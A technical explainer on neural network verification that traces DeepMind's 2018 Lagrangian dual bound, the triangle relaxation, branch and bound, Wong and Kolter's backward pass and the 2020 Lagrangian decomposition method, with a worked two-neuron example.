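# From DeepMind's dual bounds to branch-and-bound neural network verifiers: Lagrangian decomposition, OVAL, beta-CROWN and jax_verify

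## What neural network verifiers prove and how branch and bound works

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because even a small region around one image contains too many points to try. A verifier instead computes a bound, a number that the output never falls below anywhere in the set. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford found ways to compute such bounds by optimising Lagrange multipliers, numbers that set the penalty for violating each constraint. Earlier tools had used a general-purpose linear programming solver, which was much slower. The Oxford group built its verifier, OVAL, on multiplier methods, and DeepMind published a library of bounding methods, jax_verify. A separate group built the verifier α,β-CROWN, which also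 optimises multipliers. It took first place in the 2026 round of the field's yearly contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the verifier's task as either proving that every input that meets the input condition leads to an output that meets the output condition, or producing a counterexample.

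The standard case is adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. For an image that the classifier labels correctly, the input set contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount ε. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so it is robust at this image if the correct class scores highest for every image in the set. Each proof covers only one image and its neighbourhood.

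Other properties don't involve image perturbations. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has been a test case since 2017. One of its properties is that whenever an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network should never rate a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

Verifiers can treat all of these alike because a few extra layers turn the property into a single number. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe the construction in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. If the property is a linear inequality c·y > b on the outputs y, a final layer with weights c and bias −b computes c·y − b. For an "and" of several inequalities, the extra layers take the minimum of these values, and for an "or" they take the maximum. The resulting network has one output, f(x), which is positive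 exactly when the property holds at x. For robustness against one rival class, f is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival.

Verifying the property is then a minimisation problem. Let f* be the smallest value of f(x) over the input set. If f* is above 0, the property holds with margin f*. Otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. Only the sign of f* matters, so a lower bound above 0 is enough to prove the property, and any input in the set with f(x) ≤ 0 is enough to refute it.

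Adversarial attacks search for such an input, typically by following the gradient of f downhill. A successful attack shows that the property is false, but a failed one proves nothing, because a counterexample may exist where the attack did not look. The field takes this seriously, and the competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. In 2026, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

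A proof may not hold for the software that people run, because many verification algorithms are based on real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. If f* is very close to 0, the two can give it different signs. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed version of a standard execution engine and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output met the specification only to within 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise, and borderline cases can still change classification with the details of execution.

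### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to show how a bound can be correct and still useless. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = x1,
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2),
- f = 0.6 + h1 − h2.

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the most common activation in the networks that verifiers handle. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The property to prove is that f stays above 0.

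It does. When x1 is zero or negative, h2 is 0 and f is at least 0.6. When x1 is positive, h2 equals x1, and h1 is smallest at x2 = −1, where it equals max(0, 2·x1 − 1). For x1 up to 0.5, this is 0, so f = 0.6 − x1, which falls to 0.1. Above 0.5, f = 0.6 + (2·x1 − 1) − x1 = x1 − 0.4, which rises. The true minimum is therefore **0.1**, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1.

The argument went through the ReLUs case by case, which does not scale. Without ReLUs, f would be a linear function of the input, and its minimum over a box would be trivial to find. With them, the problem is NP-hard, a result that Bunel and colleagues credit to the work on Reluplex, a verifier from 2017. A method that is fast for every network is therefore unlikely to exist, so practical tools start from approximations that are quick to compute.

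### Intermediate bounds and the triangle relaxation

The crudest approximation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, take whichever end of each input's range makes the sum smallest, then whichever makes it largest. In the example:

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 lies between −2 − 1 = −3 and 2 + 1 = 3, so h1 lies in [0, 3].
- z2 = x1 lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1].
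- f is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1 = **−0.4**.

The bound is valid, but it does not show that f is positive. It combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which cannot occur together because h2 reaches 1 only when x1 = 1, and h1 is then at least 1.

The ranges for z1 and z2 are still useful. They are called intermediate bounds, and they give a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each hidden neuron's input. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes its input on, so h = z. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero, so h = 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the whole input set and causes no difficulty. A ReLU whose input can take both signs is called unstable, and both ReLUs in the example are unstable.

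For an unstable ReLU, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) to the origin and then up to (u, u). The first two inequalities keep h on or above that line, and the third keeps h on or below the straight segment joining its ends. Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the bent line, so this is called the triangle relaxation. Papers also call it the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's tool, or the LP relaxation.

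The problem is now linear, so finding the lowest f is a linear program (LP), and good LP solvers have existed for decades. The relaxed problem includes every genuine run of the network, because each one satisfies the three inequalities, but it also includes some impossible runs. Its minimum therefore cannot be higher than f*.

In the example, z1 has l = −3 and u = 3, and z2 has l = −1 and u = 1. The upper edge for the second neuron is h2 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2. Since f rises with h1 and falls with h2, the minimum has h1 on its lower edges, at max(0, 2·x1 + x2), and h2 on its upper edge. That leaves

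f = 0.6 + max(0, 2·x1 + x2) − (x1 + 1)/2 = 0.1 + max(0, 2·x1 + x2) − x1/2.

Setting x2 = −1 minimizes the middle term. The expression then falls until x1 = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so its minimum is 0.1 + 0 − 0.25 = **−0.15**. This bound is better than −0.4 but is still not a proof. At that point the relaxation allows h2 = 0.75, while the real network has h2 = 0.5. This difference of 0.25 accounts for the whole gap between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

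The triangle depends on l and u, and it shrinks as they move closer together. Tight intermediate bounds therefore help, but computing them all takes a lot of work because each hidden neuron needs two bounding problems, one for each limit. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that these computations can easily become the bottleneck. Tools therefore usually get the intermediate bounds from a fast method and reserve heavier computation for the final output. Ehlers began with interval arithmetic and then used the LP to tighten every neuron's limits, several times if necessary.

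*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much verifiers gain from solving the triangle relaxation's LP exactly. Its experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and compared the exact solution with approximations that need less compute, on image classifiers trained with and without robust training. The exact solution did little to narrow the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. This suggests that the relaxation itself limits verifiers more than how well it is solved.

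### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and weak duality

A verifier that computes one relaxed bound and stops is incomplete. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one, such as the −0.15 here, leaves the question open. A complete verifier decides every property if it has enough time. Most complete verifiers repeatedly run an incomplete one as a subroutine.

The subroutine must return a valid lower bound on the minimum. An ordinary minimisation approaches the minimum from above, so if it stops early, its value is too high to be a lower bound. Weak duality gives bounds from below. It replaces a constraint with a penalty in the objective, equal to a multiplier times the amount of violation. Any solution that satisfies the constraint has zero penalty and keeps its old value. Solutions that violate the constraint are now allowed too, which can only lower the minimum. The new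 minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on the old one, whatever the multiplier.

A one-variable example shows the effect. The minimum of x² subject to x = 1 is 1. If we drop the constraint and instead minimise x² + λ·(1 − x) over all x, the minimum is λ − λ²/4. This gives a lower bound of 0 at λ = 0, 0.75 at λ = 1, and exactly 1 at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the bound is −15, which is valid but too loose to be useful. A bad multiplier can loosen the bound but never makes it invalid, so De Palma and colleagues can stop optimising their multipliers at any moment and still have a bound that holds.

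In the example, though, even the best multipliers for the triangle relaxation cannot raise the bound above −0.15, because that is the relaxation's minimum, so getting a higher bound requires changing the problem.

### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound (BaB), a general optimisation method dating from 1960, splits the verification problem into subproblems. For a ReLU network, a verifier first computes a lower bound over the whole input set. If that bound is above 0, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it repeats four steps.

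1. **Branch.** Take an open problem, often the one with the lowest bound, and pick an unstable ReLU in it. Make two subproblems. One adds the split constraint z ≥ 0 and sets h = z; the other adds z < 0 and sets h = 0.
2. **Bound.** Compute a lower bound on f for each subproblem. One of the triangles has now collapsed into a line, so the relaxation is tighter, and the new bounds can be no worse than the old one.
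3. **Search for a counterexample.** Run the real network on some inputs, for instance the one at which the relaxation had its minimum. If f ≤ 0 at any of them, the property is false and the search ends.
4. **Prune.** Discard every subproblem whose lower bound is above 0, since it cannot contain a counterexample. Discard also any whose constraints contradict one another. When no subproblem is left, the property is proved.

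The example needs only one split, on z2. The relaxed minimum was at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1, where the real network gives 0.1, so this point is not a counterexample. In the half with z2 < 0, h2 is 0 and f is at least 0.6. In the half with z2 ≥ 0, h2 equals x1 exactly, and the LP minimises 0.6 + max(0, 2·x1 + x2) − x1, which gives 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the property is proved. Interval arithmetic would have stayed at −0.4 in the second half, because it ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same input. The choice of neuron can matter as much as the quality of the bound. Splitting on z1 instead, with the limits on z2 unchanged, would have left the LP bound at −0.15 in both halves.

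The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs and each split makes one more of them linear. If the verifier runs long enough, it reaches subproblems with no unstable ReLUs, where the relaxation is exact and the LP returns the true minimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that this argument requires the bounding method to use the split constraints. A method that ignores them can fail to detect that a subproblem is empty, and completeness is then lost unless the verifier makes computationally intensive extra checks. An LP solver meets this requirement easily, since a split constraint is one more linear inequality.

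Branch and bound can take a very long time, because 50 unstable ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs, about a million billion. It is practical only when pruning removes nearly all of these combinations early, which depends on how good the bounds are and how well the verifier chooses its splits.

### Earlier verifiers as special cases

Around 2017, neural network verifiers seemed to use several different kinds of methods. Reluplex and Planet came out of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of automated reasoning that combines logical search with arithmetic. Other tools used symbolic intervals or mixed-integer programming, which encodes the state of each ReLU as a variable equal to 0 or 1. Bunel and colleagues at Oxford, with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, argued in a short 2018 conference paper and the longer 2020 journal article that many of these verifiers were forms of branch and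 bound, differing only in what they split, how they pick the split and how they compute bounds.

| Verifier | What it splits | How it picks the split | How it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs | the ReLUs it has had to repair most often | LP with a looser upper limit, h ≤ u |
| Planet | ReLUs | no rule of priority | LP with the triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | input ranges | gradients of the output | intervals that keep track of the inputs |
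| Neurify | ReLUs | gradient scores | LP solver |

Reluplex is the hardest method to fit into the branch-and-bound framework. It keeps a trial value for every variable, repairing violated linear constraints first and then violated ReLUs one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into its two cases. In branch-and-bound terms, the repairs are a search for a counterexample, the linear constraints provide the bound and the split is the branch.

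Bunel and colleagues recombined the parts into new methods, including BaBSB, which splits the input range, uses a quick estimate to choose the best input dimension to split, and rebuilds the relaxation after every split. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB settled 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's figure about a hundred times faster. The comparison somewhat favors BaBSB, because Reluplex and Planet ran with a free LP solver and the other methods used Gurobi, a commercial solver that may well be faster. Part of the improvement comes from recomputing all the intermediate bounds at every step. A method called reluBaB does this, and it did much better than Planet, which uses the same relaxation and way of branching but doesn't recompute all the bounds.

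### The cost of an LP at every step

Those gains required more computation per subproblem. On a sample of ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, while Planet spent 0.0015 seconds. BaBSB still did better because it needed so few subproblems, but that advantage holds only for small networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have 300 hidden neurons. On a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, reluBaB, which solved an LP for every intermediate bound, did not solve even one of the simple properties within 100 seconds.

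BaBSR, the best method in those tests, dropped the slow intermediate bounds and used the LP only for the final output. One LP still took 0.17 seconds on a reduced network with 1,226 ReLUs. On the full network, it took more than 2 seconds according to one passage in the article and more than 5 according to another. At 5 seconds each, an hour allows 720 subproblems, enough to try every combination of signs for eight neurons. Bunel and colleagues identified the LP solver as the main bottleneck and called for a replacement that exploited the structure of neural networks.

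*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) tested verification using BaBSR and Gurobi on three convolutional networks for small colour images, with a limit of one hour per property.

| Network | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Properties timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,589 s | 1,343 | 10.6% |
| Wide | 2,912 s | 631 | 50.7% |
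| Deep | 3,007 s | 300 | 54.0% |

Dividing the times by the numbers of subproblems gives roughly 1.2, 4.6 and 10 seconds per subproblem. On the two larger networks, each subproblem took so much longer that far fewer fit into the hour, and over half of the properties timed out.

This problem came from how general-purpose solvers work, so a faster processor would not have fixed it. Gurobi solved the subproblems one at a time, although they are independent of each other. Standard solvers also often treat a convolution, which applies the same few weights all over an image, as a large and mostly redundant matrix. Most LP formulations give a valid bound only once the solver has reached the optimum. The dual simplex algorithm, which Gurobi used here, does produce valid bounds along the way, but each iteration takes so long that stopping early made the bounds much worse and saved comparatively little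 time. A verifier can prune a subproblem once it has any bound above 0, so it doesn't need the exact optimum. Multiplier methods can stop as soon as the bound is good enough, and they can work on hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

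## The 2018 DeepMind bound from Lagrangian relaxation

DeepMind's work on multiplier methods began in March 2018 with *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues. They replaced the LP solver with a formula that gives a valid bound for any choice of multipliers, then improved the multipliers with gradient-like steps. The paper won the best paper award at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and DeepMind released code for the method as deep-verify.

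Dvijotham and colleagues compute an upper bound on the maximum violation of a property. If the bound is below 0, no input violates the property. Here f is the negative of the violation, so each maximum becomes a minimum, and an upper bound U on the violation becomes a lower bound −U on f. Bunel and colleagues also wrote the method as a lower bound when they built on it in 2020.

### Multipliers for every layer

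Each hidden layer k of a network with n hidden layers has a linear equation, zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and an activation equation, hₖ = σ(zₖ). Here zₖ is the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons, hₖ is the vector of their outputs, h₀ is the network's input x, and σ is the ReLU or another activation function. The network's output is f = c·hₙ + d.

Minimising f is hard because these equations tie all the variables together. Dvijotham and colleagues drop the equations and charge for violating them instead. The multipliers μₖ price the linear equation of layer k, and the multipliers λₖ price its activation equation. The new objective is

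c·σ(zₙ) + d + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(hₖ − σ(zₖ)).

The first sum runs over all the hidden layers and the second over all but the last, whose activation already appears in the objective. The only remaining constraints are the input set and the box limits, which keep each z between its intermediate bounds l and u, and each h between σ(l) and σ(u).

On an actual run of the network every bracket is zero, so by weak duality the minimum over the boxes is at most f*. The multipliers can be positive or negative because an equation can fail in either direction, so an optimiser can change them without constraining their sign.

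The boxes make the new problem easy. Once the terms are sorted by variable, no term mixes two variables, and each variable has its own small problem:

- Each input x appears only in −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·x. If the input set is a box, each pixel goes to whichever end makes its term smaller.
- Each hidden output in layers 1 to n − 1 has a fixed coefficient, its entry in λₖ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. It goes to its lower limit if the coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative.
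- Each hidden input z appears in μz − λσ(z), where μ and λ are that neuron's own multipliers. In the last hidden layer, λ is fixed at −c.

For a ReLU, μz − λ·max(0, z) is two straight pieces that meet at 0. Its minimum over an unstable neuron's range is at l, 0 or u, so the solver compares the values at those three points. For a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation, the minimum is at one end of the range or at one of at most two points where the objective's slope is zero. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, needs a binary search. For any other increasing activation, the solver can split the range into short intervals and bound each one, with shorter intervals giving a tighter result.

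The bound is the sum of these minima plus the constant d − Σ μₖ·bₖ. Computing it takes one multiplication by each layer's transposed weights, about as much computation as a backward pass in training.

The method also works for input sets other than boxes, as long as linear functions are easy to minimise over them. For example, it can handle an attacker who may change at most k pixels, because the minimum comes from changing the k pixels with the largest effects.

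### The bound on the small example

The two-neuron network from the previous section has one hidden layer, so it needs no λ. It has two multipliers, μ1 for the equation z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and μ2 for z2 = x1. The objective is

0.6 + max(0, z1) − max(0, z2) + μ1·(z1 − 2·x1 − x2) + μ2·(z2 − x1).

With z1 in [−3, 3], z2 in [−1, 1] and both inputs in [−1, 1], the three minima are:

- for z1, the smallest of −3·μ1, 0 and 3 + 3·μ1;
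- for z2, the smallest of −μ2, 0 and μ2 − 1;
- for the inputs, −|2·μ1 + μ2| − |μ1|.

Adding 0.6 to their sum gives the bound.

| μ1 | μ2 | z1 minimum | z2 minimum | Input minimum | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −7.4 |

With both multipliers at zero, the bound is −0.4, the same as from interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* that zero multipliers give the interval arithmetic bound for any network. The third row matches the triangle relaxation's bound of −0.15, and no other multipliers give a better one. The bound in the last row is also valid, but it is useless.

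A solver finds good multipliers by maximising the bound. For fixed values of the variables, the objective is linear in the multipliers. The bound is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, and any local maximum is also the global maximum. (The paper instead minimises an upper bound, which is convex for the same reason.) The bound has kinks where the gradient is undefined, so Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, which can use any valid slope at a kink. The slope for each multiplier is the amount by which the current minimising values violate its equation.

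Two steps are enough in the example. At μ1 = μ2 = 0, the minimum has z2 = 1, and the inputs don't affect it, so they can be set to 0. The equation z2 = x1 is then off by 1, and a step of size 0.5 raises μ2 to 0.5. The bound is still −0.4. The minimum now has x1 = 1, and z2 can stay at 1, so the second equation holds. But with z1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the first equation is off by −2. A step of size 0.125 takes μ1 to −0.25, and the bound rises to −0.15.

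The step sizes here, and the choices among tied values, were chosen with the answer already known. A real solver has to follow a preset schedule of step sizes, and some of its steps will leave the bound unchanged, as the first step did here, or lower it. The solver can keep the best bound it has found.

### Why the optimum equals the triangle relaxation

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks their best bound always equals the optimum of Ehlers's LP, even though their objective contains the exact ReLU and not its triangle relaxation.

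The two methods give the same bound because replacing the ReLU's graph with the whole triangle does not change the minima of the one-dimensional problems. Each of these problems minimises a linear function of the pair (z, max(0, z)), and for an unstable neuron the three candidates are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). These are the corners of the triangle, and a linear function over a triangle always reaches its minimum at a corner. The exact problem and the relaxed problem therefore have the same dual. The relaxed problem is an LP, so its best dual bound equals its optimum. The published proof starts instead from the LP's dual, which has separate multipliers for the upper and lower edges of each triangle, and eliminates the extra ones.

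For ReLU networks, the method avoids the need for an LP solver, but it can prove only what an exact LP solution could also prove. It also handles sigmoid and tanh networks, whereas Ehlers's LP and most SMT-based verifiers of the time handled only piecewise linear activations.

### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

A different dual was already available. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, began with the triangle LP and took its dual directly. The multipliers of an LP's inequalities can't be negative, and here they also have to satisfy equations that link neighbouring layers. Wong and Kolter, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, found that one modified backward pass through the network produces numbers that meet all these conditions:

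1. Start with the negative of the output's coefficients, and multiply by the transposed weights to reach the last hidden layer.
2. At a ReLU that always passes its input on, keep the number. At one that always outputs zero, replace it with 0.
3. At an unstable ReLU, multiply a positive number by u/(u − l), and multiply a negative number by α, which may be anything from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply by the next transposed weights, and repeat until the pass reaches the input.

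The factor α is the slope of a line through the origin that lies on or below the ReLU. The factor u/(u − l) is the slope of the triangle's upper edge.

In the small example, the pass gives −α for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. These play the same role as μ1 and μ2, and the bound is 0.1 − |0.5 − 2·α| − α. At α = 0.25 it reaches −0.15, as before. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) rather than optimising it. For this neuron that gives α = 0.5, and the bound falls to −0.9, which is worse than interval arithmetic.

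Wong and Kolter's method did far better on deeper networks than that example suggests. On a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the true range of one output under small perturbations was 1.81 to 1.85. Their bounds followed this range closely, while simple layer-by-layer bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47. The fixed α also makes the backward pass linear, so one matrix computation can bound all the neurons in a layer. They used this to compute their intermediate bounds, one layer after another.

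The two duals differ most in how hard they are to optimise. In a deep network, the backward pass multiplies the α of one layer by terms that depend on the α of later layers. These products make the bound non-concave in α, so an ascent method can get stuck below the best value. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this by treating the multipliers of every layer as separate variables, but this adds variables and gives a poor starting point. A single backward pass produces multipliers that are consistent across layers, whereas the initial μ and λ may give a bound no tighter than interval bounds and take many steps to improve.

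The backward pass consists of operations that ordinary deep learning software can differentiate, so Wong and Kolter trained networks to have good bounds. They tested this on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, with changes of up to ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A normally trained network misclassified 1.07% of the unmodified test images and 81.68% under a strong gradient attack, and the bound certified none of the images. A network trained with the bound misclassified 1.80% of unmodified images and 4.11% under the attack, with a proof that no attack within ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 5.82%. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor and required between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training.

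### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dvijotham and colleagues wanted a verifier for networks trained in any way. Because their ReLU bound has the same optimum as the LP, they ran their main MNIST comparison on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. They measured the adversarial error rate, the share of test images that have an adversarial example within the allowed radius. The dual gave an upper bound on this rate and an attack gave a lower bound. The time limit was 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong label.

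The two bounds nearly met for changes of up to 2 units on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The rival method, from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, was a semidefinite program (SDP), a kind of convex optimisation that can capture relations between pairs of neurons. It gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. The comparison provides little evidence about larger networks with several hidden layers, because the SDP method handled only one hidden layer and Dvijotham and colleagues plotted it as giving no information on the others.

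A change of 2 units is also small compared with Wong and Kolter's ε = 0.1, which corresponds to about 26 units. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that specially trained networks had stronger results at such large radii. They see this as a difference in purpose, because those results depend on training the network to suit the bound, while their own verifier doesn't require such training.

They also verified networks trained on adversarial examples, a defence that doesn't involve any bound. One of these classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, using two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. To their knowledge, it gave the first non-trivial verified error bounds on CIFAR-10, although they called the network's quality "rather poor". They published the MNIST and CIFAR-10 verification results as curves over the radius, without a table of error rates. They gave the time limit but not the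 time the solver needed, so it is hard to tell from this paper how much faster the dual was than an LP solver on the same ReLU network.

Two other tests used more complicated properties. In one, a network tracked the activity of GitHub projects and predicted whether each would exceed 40 commits within 250 days. An attacker could alter the input features by up to 3% at every time step. The dual determined which predictions were reachable on each day, and dynamic programming combined them into a limit on how often the prediction could flip. The other test bounded the error in the sum of two MNIST digits when an attacker could split one perturbation budget between the two images. On this test, Dvijotham and colleagues again found the bounds close to what attacks achieved.

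### A network that predicts the multipliers

Solving for new multipliers at every training step would be slow, so Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second network to supply them. This verifier network takes the classifier's activations and the correct label and outputs all the multipliers (Gowal and colleagues, 2019). They trained the two networks together, the verifier to tighten the bound and the classifier to satisfy the property, and the bounds are valid even if the verifier is badly trained.

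Gowal and colleagues argue that Wong and Kolter's dual would not allow this, because its multipliers must satisfy constraints that a network would meet only approximately. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the backward pass satisfies the other conditions and leaves only the requirement that each α lie between 0 and 1. A network can easily keep its outputs in that range.

They compared the method with training on interval bounds, which is equivalent to keeping all the multipliers at zero. SVHN, in the last row, is a dataset of house number photographs.

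| Images | ε | Verified error, intervals | Verified error, learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5% | 4.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 45.92% | 41.52% |

Gowal and colleagues found these gains surprisingly small. Mostly the same team had meanwhile shown that carefully tuned interval training could reach state-of-the-art verified accuracy on larger networks. In 2019 they considered it an open question whether training needed tighter bounds. The case for tight bounds is stronger when verifying a finished network, because its weights can no longer adapt to loose ones.

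### Limits of the method

The dual needs intermediate bounds, which limit the range of z. Without them, almost any non-zero slope would send a one-dimensional minimum to minus infinity. Loose limits can also weaken the result substantially. If the range of z2 in the example were [−5, 5] instead of [−1, 1], the best bound over all multipliers would drop from −0.15 to −2.15. Dvijotham and colleagues begin with interval arithmetic and suggest running the same dual on individual neurons to tighten their limits. They can stop each run early, but the number of runs grows with the size of the network.

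The method is also incomplete, as the −0.15 in the example shows. For networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and a round (Euclidean) input region, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that a simple iteration converges to the exact worst case if the radius ε is small enough. For larger radii, they proved that an SDP comes within a constant times ε³ of it. They acknowledge that these assumptions rule out most practical cases. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks, since the ReLU has a corner at 0.

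Branch and bound could close the gap for ReLU networks, but the 2018 paper used the dual without it. A split is easy to add to the dual because it only changes a box limit. For z2 ≥ 0, the range of z2 becomes [0, 1], and the multipliers μ1 = −0.5 and μ2 = 1 give a bound of exactly 0.1. For z2 < 0, zero multipliers already give 0.6. These two bounds complete the earlier proof without an LP.

In a real search, the solver would have to find such multipliers again for thousands of subproblems, and the subgradient method is slow. Its progress depends on the step-size schedule, and it has to adjust both μ and λ until they agree across layers. The 2020 method from Oxford and DeepMind needs only one set of multipliers, and its bound is provably at least as tight for the same μ.

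## Lagrangian decomposition, the 2020 Oxford and DeepMind method

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues, a team of five researchers at Oxford and two at DeepMind, found a dual that needs one set of multipliers instead of the two in the 2018 dual. They presented it at the conference where the 2018 paper had won its award. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind co-wrote both papers, so the 2020 method builds directly on the 2018 one.

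The method uses Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel and colleagues trace to a 1987 paper by Monique Guignard and Siwhan Kim. This technique divides a problem into parts that are easy to solve on their own. If two parts share a variable, each part gets its own copy, and multipliers penalize any difference between the copies.

### Dividing the network into groups

The derivation starts from the triangle relaxation. As before, hidden layer k has inputs zₖ and outputs hₖ, and the network's output is f = c·hₙ + d. The constraints fall into groups:

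- Group 0 holds the input set and the first linear layer, z₁ = W₁x + b₁.
- Group k, for each hidden layer before the last, holds that layer's intermediate bounds, its triangles and the next linear layer, zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁.
- Group n holds the intermediate bounds and triangles of the last hidden layer, together with the output f = c·hₙ + d.

Each zₖ appears in two groups, because group k − 1 computes it and group k passes it through the ReLUs. Let aₖ be the copy in group k − 1, and keep zₖ for the copy in group k. The first linear layer becomes a₁ = W₁x + b₁, and the later ones change in the same way. The added constraints zₖ = aₖ force the copies to agree, so the problem is still the triangle relaxation. The outputs hₖ need no copies, since each appears in only one group.

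The dual drops the equations zₖ = aₖ and charges for violating them at prices ρₖ:

q(ρ) = min [ f + Σ ρₖ·(zₖ − aₖ) ]

The sum runs over the hidden layers, and all the constraints inside the groups still apply. By weak duality, q(ρ) is a valid lower bound for any ρ, whether its entries are positive or negative. This dual has one multiplier per hidden neuron, while the 2018 dual has two per neuron in every layer but the last.

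### Solving each group exactly

Once ρ is fixed, no variable appears in more than one group, so a solver can minimise over each group separately.

Group 0 contributes −ρ₁·a₁, which equals −(W₁ᵀρ₁)·x − ρ₁·b₁. If the input set is a box, the minimum is again found by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller. If the input set is a Euclidean ball, the minimizing x lies on the surface, in the direction of W₁ᵀρ₁ from the centre.

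In the other groups, substituting the linear layer for aₖ₊₁ leaves a small problem for each neuron, which is to minimise ρ·z − g·h. Here ρ is the neuron's own multiplier and g is its entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, or in −c for the last hidden layer. The pair (z, h) of an unstable neuron can be anywhere in its triangle. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so the solver compares three numbers:

- ρ·l, at the corner (l, 0);
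- 0, at the corner (0, 0);
- (ρ − g)·u, at the corner (u, u).

If a ReLU always passes its input on, then h = z and the term to minimise between l and u is (ρ − g)·z. If it always outputs zero, the term is ρ·z. In both cases the minimum is at one end of the range. The bound is the sum of all these minima plus the constant d − Σ ρₖ·bₖ.

Bunel and colleagues also give formulas for the sigmoid. Its convex hull has edges that are partly straight and partly curved, so the minimum may also lie at a point where the slope is zero. The solver uses a short numerical search to find where a straight edge meets the curve, but only once per problem, not at every step.

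### Improving the multipliers

The function q is concave, with kinks, like the 2018 bound. Its slope at ρ is the disagreement between the copies, so the solver repeats the update

ρₖ ← ρₖ + s·(zₖ − aₖ),

where s is the step size and the copies take their current minimising values. Because q has kinks and the solver maximises it, this slope is a supergradient. Bunel and colleagues feed it to Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks, with a step size that shrinks over time.

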